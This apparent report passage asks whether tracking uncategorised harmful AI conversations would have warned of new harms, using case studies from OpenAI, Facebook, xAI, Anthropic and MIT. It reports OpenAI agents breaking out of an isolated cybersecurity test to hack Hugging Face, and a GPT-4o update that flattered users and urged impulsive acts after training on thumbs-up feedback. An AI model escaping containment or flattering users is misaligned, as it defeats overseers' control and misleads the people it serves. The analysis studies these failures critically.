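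Each published figure also needs a record of the version of the category list, the full text of its definitions, the guard model and the model's instructions. Category names alone are not enough, as Llama Guard's S12 shows. For version 0.5 of their test, Vidgen and colleagues required anyone publishing results to give the test's version number and to label results from retired versions "obsolete".

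The grading standard can change even when the list of categories stays the same. AILuminate bases most of its grades on how a chatbot compares with a reference score from the best small open models. If 1.2% of a chatbot's replies break the rules and the reference is 1.0%, the chatbot is graded "Good". If the reference improves to 0.7%, the same chatbot becomes "Fair". A developer that wants to track its own progress should keep the percentage as well as the grade.

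### The cost of too many categories

A developer could keep the unplaced share low by adding a category for every group it finds. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a catalogue of more than 1,700 coded risks, which is useful to researchers comparing frameworks but far too long for a labelling list. If each risk were a category, an audit of 2,000 harmful conversations would average about one per category, too few to show a trend in most of them.

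More categories also mean more boundaries to dispute. A list of 12 has 66 possible pairs, and a list of 30 has 435. Only some pairs are easy to confuse, but labellers need a rule for each of those. Each additional hazard would also require 2,000 more test prompts per language at AILuminate's current size.

Vidgen and colleagues wrote each prompt in version 0.5 of their benchmark to fit exactly one hazard, so that no prompt counted twice. As a result, it had no prompts about terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. They were considering using tags instead, which would let one prompt belong to several categories. A small set of main categories with optional tags might suit a developer well, because the developer could add a tag for a suspected new harm without disrupting the main series of figures.

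### When the rate becomes a target

Once managers or regulators treat a low unplaced share as a sign of good safety work, staff can easily lower it by discouraging reviewers from choosing "other", adding a vague category such as "unethical acts", or narrowing the definition of harm so that odd cases count as safe. Each of these makes the figure less useful as a warning. A target could also discourage staff from looking for new harms, because each one they recognised would raise the share until somebody revised the taxonomy.

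MLCommons faces a similar problem with its benchmark. The rules for version 0.5 forbid companies from training on the test prompts and discourage tuning a model to refuse the specific topics on the hazard list. MLCommons goes further with AILuminate, keeping the official prompts and evaluator details confidential.

The best protection for the unplaced share is an independent audit of the *named* categories. Suppose company A reports 5% unplaced, and auditors find that 1% of its placed conversations don't fit their category. Company B reports 1%, but auditors find that 6% of its placed conversations don't fit. The corrected shares are about 6% for A and 7% for B, so B has the larger gap in its list despite reporting the lower share. Publishing the audit result next to the share would remove much of the reward for forcing conversations into categories that don't fit, provided the people responsible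 for the figure don't choose the auditors.

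## How harm categories were added, and whether the rate would have warned

Companies have added harm categories to their tests and policies several times in recent years, and some have published their reasons. Each addition offers a rough test of whether the unplaced share would have risen before the company acted, had anyone been tracking it. No figures for the share have been published, so the answers can only be inferred from what the harm looked like and how labellers would probably have treated it.

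### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that was markedly more sycophantic than the one before. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

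The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

None of the checks before launch stopped the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, but its launch tests had no category for it. The company said on 2 May that it was adding one.

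The unplaced share would probably not have warned OpenAI. If a model praises a weak business plan, a labeller who reads only that conversation has little reason to call the praise harmful. A reply that urges an angry user to act is easier to recognise as harmful, but the labeller might file it under an existing category such as harassment or violence. A weekly audit would also have produced at most one figure between the rollout and the rollback.

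An audit of the trial before launch would have had a better chance of giving a warning. Such a trial assigns users to the old or new version at random, so a difference in the share can't be explained by a different mix of users. Suppose each version handles 100,000 conversations, and the auditors don't know which version wrote the replies. If they find 50 unplaced items for the old version and 100 for the new one, the difference is about four times its standard error. If they find only 70 for the new one, the difference is less than twice its standard error and could well be chance. The comparison still depends on the auditors regarding damaging flattery as harmful.

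### Emotional reliance and mental health emergencies

In the same review, OpenAI reported that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI reported that the model gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. So the company was measuring this harm before it had a standard launch test for it.

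On 27 October, nearly six months after the sycophancy review, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, would join suicide and self-harm in baseline safety testing. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work, and OpenAI also drew on data from real conversations. OpenAI did not name a particular event as the reason for the additions.

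The announcement included estimates of how common such conversations were.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

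Before October, only the middle row had a baseline test. If labellers had used a list with the same gap, and had marked all these messages as harmful, the messages in the other two rows would have fitted no category. Ignoring overlap, those messages make up 0.04 of the 0.09 percentage points, or about 44% of messages in the three areas. In psychiatry, a leftover category of 60% was reason enough to question the list of diagnoses.

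It is much less certain that labellers would have marked the messages as harmful. The percentages are based on signs of a person's condition, and the model may have answered many of the messages well. Labellers might also have filed a frightened, delusional message under self-harm, the nearest category. Even the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, so ordinary reviewers would probably have disagreed often about which conversations were harmful.

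The share might also have been high without rising. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so some of these messages would have been in the traffic from the start, and a control chart would have included them in its normal level. The growth in personal advice could have produced a slow rise, which CUSUM might have caught, but reading the unplaced items every year looks more reliable here.

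Reading enough of them would have been hard, because at a true rate of 0.01%, most of what even a good detector flags is a false alarm. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find a useful fraction of the real cases, and warns that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how the model performed before OpenAI introduced two new tests. OpenAI ran the tests retrospectively on the 15 August version and compared the results with those of the 3 October version. Each score is the fraction of replies that did not break the relevant policy.

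| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Eleven older categories | 0.653 to 0.933 | 0.706 to 0.959 |

The August version did worst in the two areas that had no test when it launched. This suggests that a model can do very badly on a harm while every figure on the existing list looks acceptable. It does not prove that the missing tests caused the low scores, because OpenAI built all these tests from cases that its models handled badly, and it has probably had longer to train against the older tests.

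### "Stop the Steal" on Facebook

Facebook's list of harms failed in a different way after the November 2020 US presidential election. BuzzFeed News published the full text of an internal Facebook review of "Stop the Steal", a movement that claimed the election had been stolen. The first Facebook group with that name appeared on election night. Facebook disabled it because its comments contained a lot of hate and incitement to violence, but many others quickly replaced it.

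Most individual posts and comments did not break Facebook's rules. The company could remove a group or page only if its violations passed a threshold, so it dealt with groups and pages one at a time. According to the reviewers, Facebook did not realise that they formed a single movement until after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, nine weeks after the election.

The reviewers concluded that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm". Its rules against coordination were designed for fake accounts, but most of the people running these groups were real. *Hindsight Is 20/20*, an earlier BuzzFeed News article on the review, reports that this focus on fake accounts had held Facebook back from acting against real people. The movement was nevertheless well organised. About 67% of people who joined its groups came through invitations, and 0.3% of the inviters sent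 30% of the invitations.

NPR (2021) reports that the danger became clear to Facebook only after the Capitol attack. Some staff understood part of it much earlier. The review describes several projects on "delegitimization" (attempts to undermine trust in the election) that began soon after election night. These teams had a name for the harm but very few policies for handling it. They would have learned little from a rise in the unplaced share that they did not already suspect.

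The unplaced share probably would not have risen much anyway. A labeller reading a post that said the count was rigged would have had to decide whether it was harmful or just an angry opinion, and the reviewers admit that this was very hard to judge at the time. A post that threatened officials would have gone under violence. So the first kind of post would not have shown up in the unplaced share, and the second kind would have lowered it.

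The named categories did contain a signal. In the part of Facebook's network where the reviewers found the movement's language circulating most heavily, members produced 33% more hate and 31% more violence and incitement than the wider community. The growth of the movement's groups was even more conspicuous, since they made up almost all of Facebook's fastest-growing groups at the movement's peak.

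Labelling whole groups might have produced unplaced items where labelling individual posts did not. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 posts from one group and finds 95 that break no rule, three that are hateful and two that incite violence. All five harmful posts fit an existing category. But if the reviewer judges the group as a whole to be harmful and can't find a rule against it, the group is an unplaced item. Clio also found its spam network by looking at groups instead of single items.

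Facebook changed its approach fairly quickly after January. Fox Business' *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous* reports that early in 2021 the company adopted a strategy of stopping "harmful communities" before they spread. Under this strategy, it made groups belonging to the Patriot Party, a movement that grew partly out of "Stop the Steal", less visible and limited the movement's most active recruiters. The reviewers credit the earlier experience for this faster response.

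They also complain that different enforcement teams had labelled cases inconsistently, which made it harder to trace how the movements had changed. Even with full access to the data, Facebook might have struggled to work out its unplaced share afterwards.

### Undressing real people with Grok

The scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, involved a harm already on the company's list. In July 2025, xAI released an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. From December, journalists and regulators reported that people were using Grok's tools to make sexualised images of real women and girls and sharing them on the social network X.

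Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that at the peak in January, users had Grok digitally undress people in its public replies thousands of times an hour. The French government called the images "clearly illegal" on 2 January. On 9 January, X limited image editing to paying users, who could still use it to undress people, according to Futurism. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January.

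On 14 January, xAI announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that the restriction applied where such images are illegal, and also mentions an investigation in California.

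The January 2025 version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited the sexualisation of children, but xAI failed to enforce this rule for images. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) describes the images of minors in minimal clothing as an apparent violation of the policy.

For adults, the wording left a partial gap. The 2025 policy prohibited showing people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner", but an edit that puts a fully dressed colleague in a bikini is humiliating without being obviously pornographic. The policy's general privacy rule might have covered such an edit. A later version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, adds an item on "undressing or nudifying real persons" or otherwise showing them in an intimate or sexual context. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, first recorded this item on 12 July 2026, so if the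 scandal prompted the change, the company took at most six months to make it.

The unplaced share could have moved in either direction. Suppose an image service normally has 10,000 harmful items a month, 500 of them unplaced, and then receives 1,000 undressing requests an hour for one day.

| How labellers treat the 24,000 new items | Unplaced items | Unplaced share |
|---|---|---|
| All go under pornography or privacy | 500 of 34,000 | 1.5% |
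| A tenth go under "other" | 2,900 of 34,000 | 8.5% |

If every edit goes into an existing category, the share that fits no category falls from 5% to 1.5% on the worst day in the service's history. The count of harmful items more than triples, so a developer who watches the counts would notice immediately. In Grok's case the images were public, so xAI hardly needed a statistical warning, but it didn't respond promptly.

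### Anthropic's regrouped rules

A company can also add a category for a harm that its rules already cover. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new version of the rules for using Claude, which took effect on 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts 15 sections of universal prohibitions in the new version, up from 14.

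The new policy has a section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic added it within about a year of finding state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its rules already prohibited such campaigns, but they were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

The share of conversations that fit no category would have given no warning, because labellers already had four categories for these conversations and divided one kind of abuse among them. If a service had 80 such conversations in a month and labellers put 20 in each of four categories of 1,000 items, each category would grow by 2%, and probably nobody would notice. Grouping similar conversations across all categories, as Clio can do, would bring the 80 together.

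The section's ban on planting misleading websites so that search engines and AI systems repeat their claims may be newer than its other prohibitions. Rijo treats it as new, but Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications. Under the old rules, a labeller could probably have filed a network of such sites under disinformation, so this practice might not have raised the share of traffic that fits no category either.

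The policy also responds to new products. In 2025, Anthropic added rules on cybersecurity and on agentic use, meaning longer tasks that a model carries out largely on its own. Anthropic (2025) cited rapid advances in agentic abilities and the release of its own tools, Claude Code and Computer Use. The 2026 version adds requirements for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists six kinds of high-risk action, including steering a vehicle near people, operating machinery that could crush someone and adjusting a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.

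An unplaced share can't prompt this kind of rule in time, because it counts harms that have already appeared in the traffic. If Anthropic had waited for a cluster of conversations about robots injuring people, some people would already have been injured. Expert judgement about a new product is better suited to such risks, although experts also imagine harms that never occur.

The pace of public revisions is another limit. The previous version of the policy took effect on 15 September 2025, 14 months before the current one. A new harm that emerged soon after that date could have gone more than a year without a rule of its own. Anthropic can still enforce its broader rules and add internal labels between revisions, so the delay in detecting or stopping a harm may be much shorter.

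### Cruelty towards models

The same update adds an item to an existing section on cruel and abusive conduct, prohibiting "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Anthropic's models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the rule applies only in extreme cases where people are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing are still allowed.

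Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic assessed the model's preferences and found that it was consistently averse to harmful tasks. It also showed apparent distress when users persistently sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations when simulations let it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company gave the models a way to end persistently abusive chats while remaining highly uncertain whether they have any moral status. The rule against users being cruel to Claude followed nearly 14 months later. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reports that ending the chat remains the main way to enforce the rule, and that Anthropic gives no precise threshold.

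Whether such conversations count as unplaced depends on the definition of harm. If harm means serious harm to a *person*, a labeller should mark an hour of insults aimed at Claude as harmless, and a thousand such conversations would not change the unplaced share. If harm also includes possible harm to models, all thousand would be unplaced until the list had a rule for them. So Anthropic had to decide that the behaviour mattered before any count of it could serve as a warning.

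Conversations that Claude ends could provide a separate signal. Some involve harms already on the list, such as requests for sexual content about children, and in others the user asked Claude to end the chat. A developer could remove both kinds and read the rest. If the number remaining grew, that would show Claude was ending more conversations for reasons the list doesn't cover, though Claude may sometimes be wrong to end one.

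### A break-in by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated. No customer had asked for the break-in.

Hacking has a category on most lists of harms, but most taxonomies describe what a user requests or what a model writes in reply. Anthropic's policy, for instance, describes prohibited uses of its products and makes users responsible for the actions of agents they build or deploy. This works reasonably well when a customer's agent attacks a website, but it applies awkwardly when a developer's own agents do so in a test, because there is no customer to warn or suspend.

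The unplaced share would almost certainly have missed this, because a figure based on customers' conversations excludes internal tests. Even if a developer included the test logs, labellers would probably file the break-in under hacking, which describes the act correctly but doesn't indicate that an agent initiated it.

It would help if labellers recorded separately, for each task, whether the user asked for something harmful and whether the agent did something harmful. Suppose an audit of 2,000 tasks finds 30 in which the agent did something harmful, and in 12 of those 30 the request was harmless. Those 12 would deserve attention even if every action fit a named category, because blocking harmful requests would not have prevented them.

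### Three additions to MIT's incident tracker

Researchers who classify incidents from news and public reports have also needed categories that their lists lacked. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. According to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, ten of its 13 categories are based on a list from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT added the other three: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

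MIT does not give a date or a specific reason for the additions. The researchers most likely relied on expert judgement, since they were adapting an existing list for a new purpose. Child sexual exploitation was not a new harm, so its addition either corrects an omission or separates out cases that previously fell under broader headings. Psychological harm may have become more prominent with chatbots, but it existed before them.

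This is the only one of these cases with public data for a retrospective test. The tracker rates every incident in all 13 categories, from negligible (which includes no reported harm) to catastrophic. Someone could take all the incidents with at least one rating above negligible and count those with such ratings only in the three added categories. The ten original categories would have left these incidents unplaced.

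Suppose one year has 200 incidents rated above negligible, and 12 of them qualify only because of the new categories. The original list would have had an unplaced share of 6%. If the share was 6% and then 7% in the two years before, the list had a steady gap. If it was 2% and then 3%, the share was rising, and tracking it could have warned the researchers that the list needed changing.

The test would be imperfect. A chatbot conversation that contributed to both distress and a financial loss would not count as unplaced, even though the original list covered only one of those harms. The model's ratings can also be wrong, although MIT reports that they match expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings match each other. The scale applies only to single incidents, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

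### What prompted the changes

The table sorts the cases by their main trigger. Several had more than one, and the last column is inference throughout.

| Trigger | Case | Time taken | Would the unplaced share have warned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal data | OpenAI's sycophancy tests | Three days to detect the problem, eight to announce the tests | Probably not |
| Internal data | Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns | About a year or less after Anthropic saw the misuse | No, since existing rules covered it |
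| Internal data and expert judgement | OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies | Nearly six months after the sycophancy review | Perhaps, through a high level more than a rise |
| Public crisis | Facebook's strategy against harmful communities | A few months after the election | Not if labellers judged posts separately |
| Press and regulators | xAI's rule on undressing real people | At most six months after the peak | Uncertain; the total count would have |
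| Lawsuit | None of these documents names one | – | – |
| Expert judgement | Anthropic's rule on cruelty to models | Nearly 14 months after Claude could end abusive chats | Only if harm to models already counted |
| Expert judgement | MIT's three added harm types | Unknown | Possibly, and public data could test it |
| New product | Anthropic's rules for physical actions | Unknown | No, since the rules are meant to come before the harm |
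| New product | The agents' break-in at Hugging Face | No dated new category | No, since it happened in a test |

The empty row for lawsuits is weak evidence that lawsuits don't matter, because a company that is being sued, or expects to be, has good reason not to write that a legal claim made it change its tests. OpenAI's account of its mental health work is about clinicians and measurements, but outside pressure could have influenced the timing without being mentioned.

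No company in these cases credits a count of leftover items. Such a count might not have helped, but it is equally possible that nobody was keeping one. The fastest warning in the table came from users who noticed a change in a product they used every day. Most new harms will be less obvious to the people affected. Someone whose photograph is altered may not know for weeks, and someone who relies heavily on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

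### Selection bias in published reviews

We can't estimate from these cases how often the unplaced share would work as a warning, because companies mostly publish reviews when something has gone badly wrong. If a developer notices 30 unusual conversations, adds a category and stops the harm within a week, it has little reason to write about it.

The published record could make the unplaced share look less reliable than it is. Suppose that 100 new harms appear over several years, and the share gives early warning of 60. Companies deal with those quietly and publish reviews of only three. Of the 40 harms that the share misses, ten become scandals and lead to public reviews. A reader would find 13 reviews, ten of them about missed harms, which suggests a failure rate of 77% when the actual rate is 40%.

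The bias can also make the method look better than it is. Suppose the share missed 40 of 100 known harms, and another 50 harms never come to anyone's attention. The share missed those too, so its miss rate is 90 out of 150, or 60%, rather than 40%. No collection of reviews can include those 50 harms.

How these documents became public also affects what they contain. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish about themselves. Facebook's review was an internal document that became public only because someone leaked it, and it is more candid than a typical company statement. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that its authors had posted it to a wide audience by mistake, and NPR reports that it was later among the whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures to US authorities.

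MIT's tracker has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Volunteers submit the reports in the AI Incident Database, and MIT warns that some sampling bias is inevitable. Volunteers are far more likely to report a dramatic failure by a famous chatbot than a minor one by an obscure product. If they become more interested in psychological harm, for example, they will report more cases of it even if it has not become more common.

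Hindsight is also a problem, because by March 2021 Facebook's reviewers knew which of the many angry groups mattered and could look for the signals that set them apart. In November they would have seen the same signals among many others. Published reviews almost never mention false alarms either. If the unplaced share rose five times in a year and only one rise involved a new harm, the other four would probably go unpublished, even though they would determine whether anyone still took the alarm seriously.

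A developer could avoid much of this by keeping a log from the start. Each time someone investigates a rise or a suspicious group of unplaced items, they would record the date, the number of conversations, the explanation and what the company did. After a few years, the log would include false alarms and little-noticed successes as well as failures.

For harms that already have a category, relabelling old traffic is the nearest substitute. OpenAI, for example, could randomly sample conversations from each month between January and September 2025, remove the two newer areas from its list and ask auditors to label the samples, with "other" as an option. The auditors should not know which harms were added later. If the share labelled "other" rose during those months, tracking it would have been useful. If it stayed low because the auditors filed the conversations under self-harm or called them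 harmless, tracking it would not have helped, even though the harm was present in the data.
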